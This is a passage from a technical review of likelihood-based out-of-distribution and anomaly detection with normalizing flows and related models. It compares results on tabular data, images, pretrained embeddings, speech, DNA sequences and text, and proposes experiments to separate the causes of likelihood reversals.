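| Detector | No added columns | About four times as many columns |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Gaussian mixtures (EGMM) | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Isolation forest | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The two density methods lost the most, so extra columns can especially harm likelihood scores on real tables, but the averages stayed above 0.5.

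We would expect this even with a perfect model. A column with the same distribution in normal and anomalous rows, independent of all the others, adds noise to the log-likelihood without changing the average gap. Suppose that, on the useful columns, the log-likelihood of a normal row exceeds that of an anomaly by 5 on average, with a variance of 10. If the differences follow a bell curve, AUROC is about 0.94. Each irrelevant standard Gaussian column adds 1 to the variance, so 90 of them lower AUROC to about 0.69. Adding more would bring it closer to 0.5 but never below. Extra columns can cause a reversal only if anomalies have typical values in them more consistently than normal rows do.

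### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Kim and colleagues measure overall correlation indirectly, through intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. When features are strongly related, this number is smaller than the number of features. Ordinary correlation coefficients compare only two features at a time, so they miss relations that involve many. Kim and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension mainly with a method called TwoNN.

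Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). For each data point, it takes the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes μ = r₂/r₁. If density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, the part of the ball within r₂/μ of the centre has a share μ^(−d) of its volume, so the probability that the ratio is at most μ is

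F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

In two dimensions, a quarter of points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, but in ten dimensions only about one point in a thousand does. TwoNN calculates the ratio of these two distances, μ, for every point and plots −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most μ. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is the estimated dimension.

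The density cancels out. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) explains that the density has to be uniform only within the distance to the second neighbour. This makes TwoNN practical for data whose density varies. In experiments for *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), it was among the best of the estimators that treat data as locally flat.

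TwoNN is also sensitive to noise because it relies on such short distances. Small random errors in every column can make data that really vary in only a few directions seem to vary in many. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the estimate changes with distance. Duplicate rows, which are common in tables, are also a problem because they make r₁ zero and leave the ratio undefined.

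To check that correlation lowers the estimated dimension, Kim and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with 10 and 50 features. The correlation between features i and j was ρ^|i−j|, so it was strongest between adjacent features. As ρ rose towards 1, the estimate fell far below the number of features. Such data still vary in every direction for any ρ below 1, but the variation in some directions becomes too small to detect at the distances between neighbouring points. With 50 features, the estimate was too low even when ρ was zero.

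### Why the intrinsic-dimension ratio settles little

Kim and colleagues divide the estimated intrinsic dimension by the number of features and interpret a low ratio as strong correlation.

| Dataset | Features | TwoNN estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 15 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 11 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 9 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 7 | 0.002 |
| magicgamma | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
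| landsat | 36 | 14 | 0.39 |
| satellite | 36 | 15 | 0.42 |
| waveform | 21 | 17 | 0.81 |

The ratios for the four image sets are all below 0.02, while those for the four tables range from 0.39 to 0.81. But the estimates cover similar ranges, 7 to 15 for the images and 7 to 17 for the tables. The Satellite table and the MNIST image set both have an estimate of 15. Nearly all the difference in the ratio comes from the number of features in its denominator, so the ratio cannot separate the effect of correlation from that of dimension.

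The ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features shows that pixels are highly redundant. In Kim and colleagues' simulated data with independent features, by contrast, the estimated dimension stayed close to the number of features. However, redundancy depends partly on how the data were recorded. Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a 2×2 block adds no information and leaves its intrinsic dimension unchanged, but cuts the ratio to a quarter.

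The estimates for tables also depend on the method. Sampling only half the rows changed the TwoNN estimate by at most one on the eight tables Kim and colleagues tested, and standard rescaling changed it by at most two. But a PCA-based method estimated 2 for satellite, landsat and waveform, where TwoNN estimated 15, 14 and 17. With the PCA estimates, the three ratios would be between 0.06 and 0.10. Kim and colleagues rely on the general trend rather than exact values, but we can't be sure from these estimates how close tables come to having independent columns.

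They also looked for a link between the ratio and performance. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower among 14 detectors, 82% had a ratio below 0.5. This means little without the same figure for the other 19 tables. If about 82% of those also had ratios below 0.5, there would be no link. Ranking third or lower also doesn't necessarily mean the flow failed. On WDBC, a table of breast cancer measurements, it ranked below third with an AUROC of 0.979.

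Kim and colleagues list TwoNN estimates for ten tables. The flow ranked first or second on four of them, with ratios of 0.14, 0.50, 0.70 and 1.00, and third or lower on the other six, with ratios of 0.19, 0.30, 0.39, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.81. The ratios tend to be higher where the flow did well, but ten tables are too few to establish a link, and none of them shows a reversal.

A further problem is that correlation in the training data does not determine the direction of the likelihood gap. The simulated Gaussians make this easy to check. Let P have correlation ρ between neighbouring features and Q have correlation r, with the same means and variances. For a perfect model of P, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q works out as

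gap = (d − 1) ρ (ρ − r) / (1 − ρ²)

For positive ρ, the averages are reversed only if the OOD data are more strongly correlated than the training data. With ten features, ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the gap is −2.4. Swapping the two correlations changes it to +17.1.

Strong correlation in normal rows helps detection when anomalies break the usual relations. It hurts detection when OOD data follow those relations even more closely, as smooth images of house numbers do for a model trained on rougher photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues also attributed this failure to relations between pixels that carry over to OOD images. Weak correlation between columns can't be the general reason tables avoid this failure, because it also makes broken relations harder to detect.

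### Convolution and the type of flow

The component experiment also shows that a severe reversal does not require convolution. Its RealNVP had no convolutional layers, and each PCA component combines pixels from across the image, so the network's design could not favour neighbouring pixels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was still only 0.126, not much better than the 0.072 of the convolutional Glow on full-size images.

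PCA preserves the difference in smoothness, because smooth images have small values in the components that describe fine detail. Even a plain Gaussian fitted to the components would tend to give such images high likelihoods. Convolution can still make a reversal worse. Schirrmeister and colleagues largely eliminated the one between FashionMNIST and MNIST by removing convolution. The two experiments used different images, flows and input features, so we cannot tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

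The choice of flow made little difference on tabular data. NICE, whose additive layers only shift values, did slightly better than RealNVP, which can also scale values differently for each row.

| Measure over 47 tables | NICE | RealNVP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.8575 | 0.8480 |
| Mean rank among 14 detectors | 3.74 | 4.45 |
| Tables in top two | 40% | 30% |
| Tables ranked ninth or lower | 6% | 9% |

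RealNVP is more expressive than NICE. Kim and colleagues cite a proof by Draxler and colleagues that volume-preserving flows such as NICE cannot approximate every distribution. RealNVP also beat all 13 competing detectors on average, which is evidence against the idea that NICE avoids reversals because it is too simple to fit the data closely. The comparison between RealNVP and NICE slightly favours NICE, because Kim and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for RealNVP and otherwise used the settings chosen for NICE.

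The masked autoregressive flow (MAF) did worse than NICE on five of the seven tables where it trained stably. The largest differences were on glass (0.768 for MAF against 0.887 for NICE) and ionosphere (0.841 against 0.958). The choice between additive and affine layers does not explain the contrast with images either, because Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal on photographs with both kinds.

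### Gaussians with equal entropy

Network design had a clearer effect in a simulation by Kim and colleagues. They tested NICE and RealNVP on two Gaussians with the same entropy but different means, and AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of features rose.

When the means of the two Gaussians were far apart, the AUROC of NICE fell sharply between 1,000 and 5,000 features. When the means were closer, it fell at far fewer features. RealNVP gave similar results in three of four settings. At high dimensions, points from both Gaussians mapped to latent vectors of nearly the same length, so the likelihood could no longer separate them. RealNVP's volume term slightly favoured the OOD points, but it was too small to matter much.

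The number of features and training points cannot be the whole cause of the failure, which occurred with LeakyReLU units, whose output is a straight line with one bend, but not with hyperbolic tangent units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Some loss of accuracy is still unsurprising, since the number of features went up to 15,000 with only 10,000 training points.

Kim and colleagues leave the cause open. An untested possibility is that the flow learns to centre each row using the row's own values. Suppose every feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. An additive layer could subtract either a constant 10 or the average of the first half of a row from the second half. With 1,000 features, that average is almost always within 0.1 of 10, so both solutions fit the training data about equally well. But the second solution would also centre a foreign row with a mean of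 5, making it look the same as a training row in latent space.

LeakyReLU units can pass on an average of any size, whereas hyperbolic tangent units level off. If this difference explains the failure, it would be the same kind of failure as on images, where a rule for predicting some values from others also works on out-of-distribution data. It would also suggest that tables with many columns that rise and fall together are at risk. Kim and colleagues did not observe the failure on real data.

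### The choice of pairs

Reversals may seem more typical of images than they are because researchers happen to test image models on simpler OOD data. Schirrmeister and colleagues scored several OOD datasets with the same trained models, so their results can test this. The table gives AUROCs for Glow and for PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels in sequence and is not a flow.

| Training data / OOD data | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
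|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.103 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.663 | 0.717 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| SVHN / LSUN | 0.996 | 0.994 |

The choice of OOD data matters a great deal. Changing only the OOD dataset moved Glow's AUROC from 0.103 to 0.663, with the number of features, the training data and the network held fixed. Replacing Glow with PixelCNN++ changed AUROC by at most 0.054 on the same dataset pairs, but both models are convolutional, so this comparison does not test the effect of convolution.

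Of the nine dataset pairs in this experiment, only the two with SVHN as OOD data showed a severe reversal. SVHN appears in many of the best-known failures, and its images are unusually smooth. Osada and colleagues even claim that image complexity can arbitrarily control a flow's likelihood. A benchmark with mostly noisy or highly detailed OOD images would make likelihood look like a good detector for photographs.

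A fairer comparison with tables would use image anomalies that resemble those in tables. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on one type of brain scan and treated three other types as OOD data. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than chance, but it did not tend to rank the OOD scans as more likely than the in-distribution ones.

On tables, Emmott and colleagues measured how scattered the anomalies were with the log of the ratio of normal-row variance to anomaly variance. A positive value means the anomalies vary less than the normal rows. Density methods should give anomalies higher likelihoods than normal rows on benchmarks with positive values if scattered anomalies are the only thing that prevents this error on tables.

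The Gaussian mixtures and the kernel density estimate did only somewhat worse on benchmarks with a value above 0.25, where normal rows have at least 28% more variance than anomalies. Both had an average AUROC of 0.67 on these benchmarks, compared with 0.72 over all benchmarks. Isolation forest fell from 0.75 to 0.68, so the effect was not specific to density methods.

Tightly grouped anomalies in tables are therefore usually detectable, presumably because they also lie away from the centre of the normal data or break relations between columns. For Gaussian data with independent features, anomalies still have a lower average log-likelihood despite a 28% difference in variance if each column's mean shifts by more than 0.47 standard deviations.

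Two features of this study limit the comparison. Emmott and colleagues left out benchmarks on which all eight of their detectors failed to beat chance, which raises the averages. This removed 97% of the benchmarks built from the yeast data, so flows are not the only detectors that struggle with those data. They also trained on unlabelled mixtures of normal and anomalous rows, so a tight group of anomalies could raise its own estimated density. Flows trained only on normal rows should have less trouble with such groups.

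Researchers' choices also affect how scattered the anomalies are. When a dataset's two classes were the same size, Emmott and colleagues treated the one with greater variance as anomalous, because this gave them more freedom to select tight or scattered groups. Without that selection step, the rule would favour likelihood-based detection. How researchers pair normal and anomalous data therefore probably explains much of the contrast between images and tables. It doesn't explain all of it, because density methods still worked on many tables whose anomalies varied less than the normal rows.

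### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would start from a pair of datasets with a known reversal, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and change one factor at a time.

| Change | What stays fixed | Cause tested |
|---|---|---|
| Use 16 pixels scattered across the image instead of a 4×4 patch | Number of features, value ranges, network, datasets | Correlation |
| Join 1, 4, 16 or 64 patches from different images of the same dataset into one row | Correlation within patches, intrinsic-dimension ratio, network, datasets | Number of features |
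| Rearrange the pixels of every image in the same random order | Number of features, correlations, datasets | Convolution's preference for neighbours |
| Select OOD images that are smoother or rougher than the training images | Number of features, training data, network | Choice of pairs |

The first two changes need a fully connected network, because scattered pixels and joined patches no longer form a natural image. If correlation matters, the 4×4 patch should produce a stronger reversal than the 16 scattered pixels. Joining patches adds independent blocks of features, which is the case Kim and colleagues' theorems cover. Under an exact density, the log-likelihood of the joined patches is the sum of their individual log-likelihoods, so joining more patches would worsen a reversal seen on single patches and improve a correct ranking. Any other result from a trained flow would be evidence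 of fitting error.

Rearranging the pixels does not change how the exact density ranks images, so any change in AUROC must come from the model. A convolutional flow would lose the benefit of having related pixels next to each other, while a fully connected flow should perform about the same. If the reversal weakened only for the convolutional flow, this would be good evidence that the flow's inductive bias contributes to the reversal.

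The same approach would work on tables. Researchers could select anomalies from one class with the same average values but a smaller or larger spread. They could raise correlation by copying each column and adding a little independent noise to the copy. If the noise has the same distribution in normal and anomalous rows, the exact average gap does not change, so any reversal would have to come from the flow.

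Each test should include several training runs, since two versions of the same 1,024 components may differ by 0.105 in AUROC from fitting alone. It should also include a nearest-neighbour detector and a classifier trained with labels. If their AUROCs also move towards 0.5, the change has removed the information needed to tell the groups apart, and a similar move in the flow's AUROC is little evidence about likelihood.

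## Embeddings, text, speech and genomes

Some data share only some of the properties that make images difficult, which helps separate the possible causes. An embedding, the vector of features that a pretrained network computes from an input, has hundreds of columns in no particular order, like a wide table, but it can be computed from the same photographs whose pixel likelihoods are reversed. Speech, DNA and text are ordered, as pixels are, so a model can predict each element from the ones near it.

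### Photographs as rows of features

Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, to extract 1,792 features from each image in three datasets. They trained a RealNVP with fully connected networks on the features of one dataset and tested it on the other two. The table compares this model's AUROCs with those of their RealNVP trained on pixels.

| Training data / OOD data | Pixels | Embeddings |
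|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Both severe reversals disappear with the embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels, because the embeddings still have more than half as many features as the 3,072 pixel values.

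Only the pixel flow was convolutional, but that probably explains little of the difference in results. Kim and colleagues trained a fully connected RealNVP on principal components, and it still showed a severe reversal for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Those components preserve the difference in smoothness between the two datasets, but a classifier can discard much of it because smoothness hardly helps to distinguish a horse from a truck.

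The AUROC of 0.733 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is still poor. Kirichenko and colleagues did not run a second detector on the same features, so the low score could come from the likelihood or from the features EfficientNet extracts from house numbers.

### The embedding sets in ADBench

ADBench includes ten sets of embeddings, five from images and five from text. Kim and colleagues compared their NICE flow with six other deep detectors on all ten, and the flow did best on nine.

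| Embedding set | Flow | Best other deep detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| agnews (news) | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 0.655 | 0.609 |
| imdb (film reviews) | 0.501 | 0.540 |

None of the ten sets is reversed, although the result on imdb is at chance. Each set contains its own normal and anomalous rows, so the SVHN result measures how well a detector separates rows within SVHN, not how well it tells house numbers from other photographs. All seven detectors scored below 0.6 on SVHN, which suggests that the embeddings contain little information about the difference between its normal and anomalous rows.

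Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of reversals to intrinsic dimension. Using TwoNN, they estimated intrinsic dimensions of 23 for the CIFAR-10 embeddings and 18 for the SVHN embeddings, compared with 11 and 7 for the pixels. Since the embeddings have 512 features, their ratio of intrinsic dimension to feature count is about ten or more times that of the pixels. They interpret this higher ratio as weaker correlation.

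This explanation has two problems. First, an encoder computes the embedding from the pixels, and a smooth function cannot create independent directions of variation, so an increase from 11 to 23 must be at least partly estimation error. Their other estimator gave 26 and 19 for the pixels, which would mean no increase. Second, the new ratios, about 0.04, are far closer to those of pixels than to the 0.39 to 0.81 they reported for four typical tables, so strong redundancy among features evidently does not prevent likelihood from working.

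### How much of the success belongs to the encoder

The best evidence comes from *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), by Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (not the Ding and colleagues who built MacrOData). They trained a diffusion model on embeddings of ImageNet-1K photographs and computed likelihoods by treating the diffusion process as a continuous flow. The OOD data were four other photograph collections.

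The table gives average AUROCs for five transformer encoders of about the same size, each with 768 output features. The last column is for a nearest-neighbour detector on the same embeddings.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | with labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | without labels, 142 million images | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | without labels, ImageNet-1K | 0.872 | 0.873 |
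| DeiT | with labels, ImageNet-21K | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| MAE | without labels, ImageNet-1K | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Changing the encoder shifts the likelihood's AUROC by up to 0.31, while changing the detector shifts it by less than 0.03, so successful detection depends mostly on the encoder.

DINO and MAE are useful to compare because they have the same architecture, number of features and training images, but different training tasks. MAE fills in hidden patches of an image, while DINO gives similar features to different crops of the same image. Filling in patches rewards knowledge of local pixel structure, which may be why MAE's embeddings share some of the weaknesses of pixels. With MAE, the likelihood detected a collection of textures well, at 0.891, but fell somewhat below chance on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, at 0.414. The nearest-neighbour score was also below chance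 on iNaturalist, at 0.480, so the failure is not specific to likelihood.

The encoder's training data matter too. Ding and colleagues treated tissue images without tumours as in-distribution and images with tumours as OOD. Likelihood reached 0.894 with an encoder pretrained on pathology images, but only 0.613 with DINO, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. A density model cannot recover a difference that the encoder has discarded. The broad collections used to train ViT and DINOv2 may well have included images similar to those treated as OOD, which would make these tests easier than detecting images that are new to both the encoder and the density model.

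With embeddings, the density model still has to fit the data well. Ding and colleagues varied the depth, learning rate and training time of their diffusion model on DINOv2 embeddings, and the versions that gave held-out ImageNet images higher average likelihoods also detected out-of-distribution images better. On pixels, a better fit does not reliably improve detection.

### When density is the best possible score

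*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives a condition under which likelihood is the optimal detector. If the in-distribution density p and the OOD density q are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no score has a higher AUROC than the ratio q(x)/p(x). When q is uniform wherever p is positive, this ratio is a constant divided by p(x), so ranking inputs from lowest to highest density, with the lowest flagged first, is optimal.

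Uniformly distributed data in pixel space are random noise, which the simple likelihood test already detects perfectly. Images of house numbers occupy a tiny part of that space, so the result doesn't guarantee anything about them.

Järve and colleagues suggest that one can always transform the data so that the OOD inputs become uniform. Such a transformation exists for a single continuous distribution known in advance, but it depends on that distribution, which nobody knows when a detector is deployed. A good encoder might spread many kinds of OOD images fairly evenly through its feature space, but they did not test this experimentally.

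The diffusion model was trained on features from a ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier already trained on the in-distribution data. The table gives average AUROCs for "near" OOD images, which are more similar to the training images, and "far" OOD images, which are less similar.

| Training data and OOD group | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
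| CIFAR-10, far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood nearly matches the nearest-neighbour method and scores 0.933 against SVHN. On ImageNet-200, it does worse than a single Gaussian fitted to the same features. The encoder preserved the relevant information even here, since the nearest-neighbour method could use it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

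A flow can outperform the usual detectors on a narrower task. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to classify organs in horizontal CT slices of the abdomen, then fitted a small RealNVP flow to its features. The flow distinguished these slices from eight other sets of medical images with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.881 for the best of ten other detectors.

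The flow detected skin, eye, blood and tissue images perfectly, and chest X-rays almost perfectly. The averages that Lotfi and colleagues report imply an AUROC of about 0.82 on CT slices of the abdomen taken in the other two directions. The flow used features from all five stages of the ResNet, whereas several of the other methods used only the last layers, so part of its advantage may come from the additional features. On a second benchmark, which consists of brain scans with realistic changes of scanner, disease and patient group, its AUROC was 0.846.

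### Speech

In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children reading aloud. They used F5-TTS, a continuous flow for generating speech that was trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings. They computed the likelihood only for the part of each recording containing the sound being tested and used the rest as context, so that the speaker's voice and background noise would affect the score less.

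Correct sounds tended to receive higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.641. Comparing the likelihood under two conditions raised the AUROC to 0.668. Likelihood therefore separates the two only weakly, but the ranking is not reversed on average. Cao and colleagues show one reversal, in which a mispronunciation of the vowel in "cat" received a higher likelihood than the correct vowel. Pure noise was easy to distinguish from both, as it is with images.

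Another score from the same flow worked better. F5-TTS was trained on straight paths between noise and speech, so Cao and colleagues measured how straight each sound's path was. The two-condition version of this score reached 0.738. A detector built on speech recognition reached 0.915, so the recordings contain far more information about pronunciation than either score uses.

Cao and colleagues suggest that most of the change in density along a path comes from making the sound continuous and speech-like, and that the density therefore depends little on which sound it is. They did not test this directly, but it fits the task, because a child who says the wrong vowel usually still produces an ordinary vowel, with the same smooth transitions from one moment to the next.

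### DNA sequences and the background likelihood ratio

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict each letter of bacterial DNA from the letters before it. The OOD sequences came from classes of bacteria discovered after 2016. The model's likelihood detected them with an AUROC of 0.626 and depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and can be the same in unrelated bacteria.

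Suppose a model has learned only that G and C each make up 30% of the letters, and A and T 20% each. Replacing an A or T with a G or C raises the log-likelihood by log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.405. A foreign sequence of 250 letters with 70% GC-content has 25 more Gs and Cs than a typical training sequence of that length, so its log-likelihood is about 10.1 higher, whatever order its letters are in.

Ren and colleagues treat each input as a mixture of background, such as letter frequencies, and semantic content, such as the short patterns that characterise a group of bacteria. To cancel the background, they subtract the log-likelihood under a second model:

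LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The background model p₀ has the same architecture as p but is trained on mutated sequences, in which each letter has a fixed chance, typically 10% to 20%, of changing to one of the other three. The mutations destroy most longer patterns but barely change the letter frequencies. In the example, a mutation rate of 15% changes the frequencies to 29% and 21%, and the foreign sequence's lead falls from 10.1 to 2.1.

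The ratio raised AUROC to 0.755, a clear improvement, but a foreign sequence still gets a higher ratio than an in-distribution one in about a quarter of pairs. Ren and colleagues tuned the mutation rate on OOD bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they report that simulated foreign data can be used instead.

The likelihood-ratio method works only if both models capture the background equally well and the background is irrelevant to the task. But unusual GC-content can be a sign of a foreign organism, and the ratio discards most of that evidence.

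### Why genomic tables might behave like images

A genomic table has one row per sample and often tens of thousands of columns, such as the activity of each gene. Kim and colleagues excluded these tables from their study, so their finding that reversals are rare does not cover raw genomic tables. They argue that analysts rarely use such tables raw, and cite a method that condenses more than 25,000 genes into far fewer gene sets.

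Gene-expression tables resemble images. Their columns all measure the same kind of quantity over similar ranges, and the expression levels of genes that work together rise and fall together. A flow could predict one gene's level from those of its partners, and the same relations might hold in tissue absent from its training data, just as neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any photograph.

A mixed sample could cause a reversal. Suppose a laboratory accidentally combines material from two patients, and every value in the resulting row is the average of theirs. If normal samples follow a Gaussian with 100 independent directions of variation, the mixture has half the usual variance in each direction, and a perfect model would give it a log-likelihood 25 higher on average than that of a normal sample. With only two such directions, the difference would be 0.5.

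Genomic tables also differ from images in that their columns have no spatial order and often far outnumber their rows. Even if a flow trained on such a table gave higher likelihoods to out-of-distribution data than to in-distribution data, estimation error would be as plausible a cause as correlation.

### Text

The log-likelihood of a text under a language model is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. No term can exceed zero, so longer texts tend to score lower. A fluent 40-token review averaging −2 per token scores −80, while an odd 10-token message averaging −3 per token scores −30. Researchers therefore usually divide by length, or report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token.

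*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) adapts the language model GPT-2 to one dataset at a time and uses perplexity to detect texts from another. It distinguishes background shift, a change of domain or style, from semantic shift, the appearance of new categories. The table compares perplexity with the confidence of a classifier trained on the same data.

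| Training data / OOD data | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) / business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) / business reviews (Yelp) | background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Five news categories / 36 other categories | semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopedia categories / ten others | semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity scored between 0.680 and 0.989 across 12 background shifts and beat the classifier on all but one. It did worse than the classifier on both semantic shifts. None of the 14 pairs was reversed.

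Background therefore strongly affects language models, as it does image models, but it affects detection differently. Text from another domain usually contains words and phrases that are harder to predict, which lowers its likelihood, whereas an image from a simpler dataset contains pixels that are easier to predict. Repetitive text is the closest equivalent to a smooth image, because each repeated phrase makes the next one easier to predict. Arora and colleagues found that repetition significantly raised the probability of a text and easily misled the model.

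Frequency has a similar effect. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how far out of distribution a statement is for a model. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity correlated strongly with how often a statement's short word sequences occurred in that text. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the training data cover a text. But a rare name or unusual phrasing can raise perplexity even when the text belongs to the training domain, and a text from outside that domain can have low perplexity if it is made of stock phrases.

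These effects remain large in recent work on detecting AI-generated text, where detectors often treat high likelihood as a sign of machine writing. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), the average score was −2.44 for human academic text, −2.08 for human web text and about −1.90 for machine text. The gap between the two kinds of human writing was about twice the gap between human web text and machine text. A threshold set on academic writing would therefore flag much ordinary web text as machine-written.

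Scores are more reliable for longer texts, even when they are averaged over tokens. The standard deviation of the scores for human text was 0.83 with 64 tokens and 0.42 with 512. If tokens varied independently, eight times the length would have reduced it to 0.29, but differences in topic and style do not average out.

A background model helps here too. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) describes detectors that wrongly flag formal human writing as AI-generated because its wording is predictable. Dividing by the likelihood under a GPT-2 adapted to a broad collection of human text raised AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 when the human texts came from the New York Times. The 0.992 is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best weight for the background model. The correction made the detector worse at recognising text from other AI generators.
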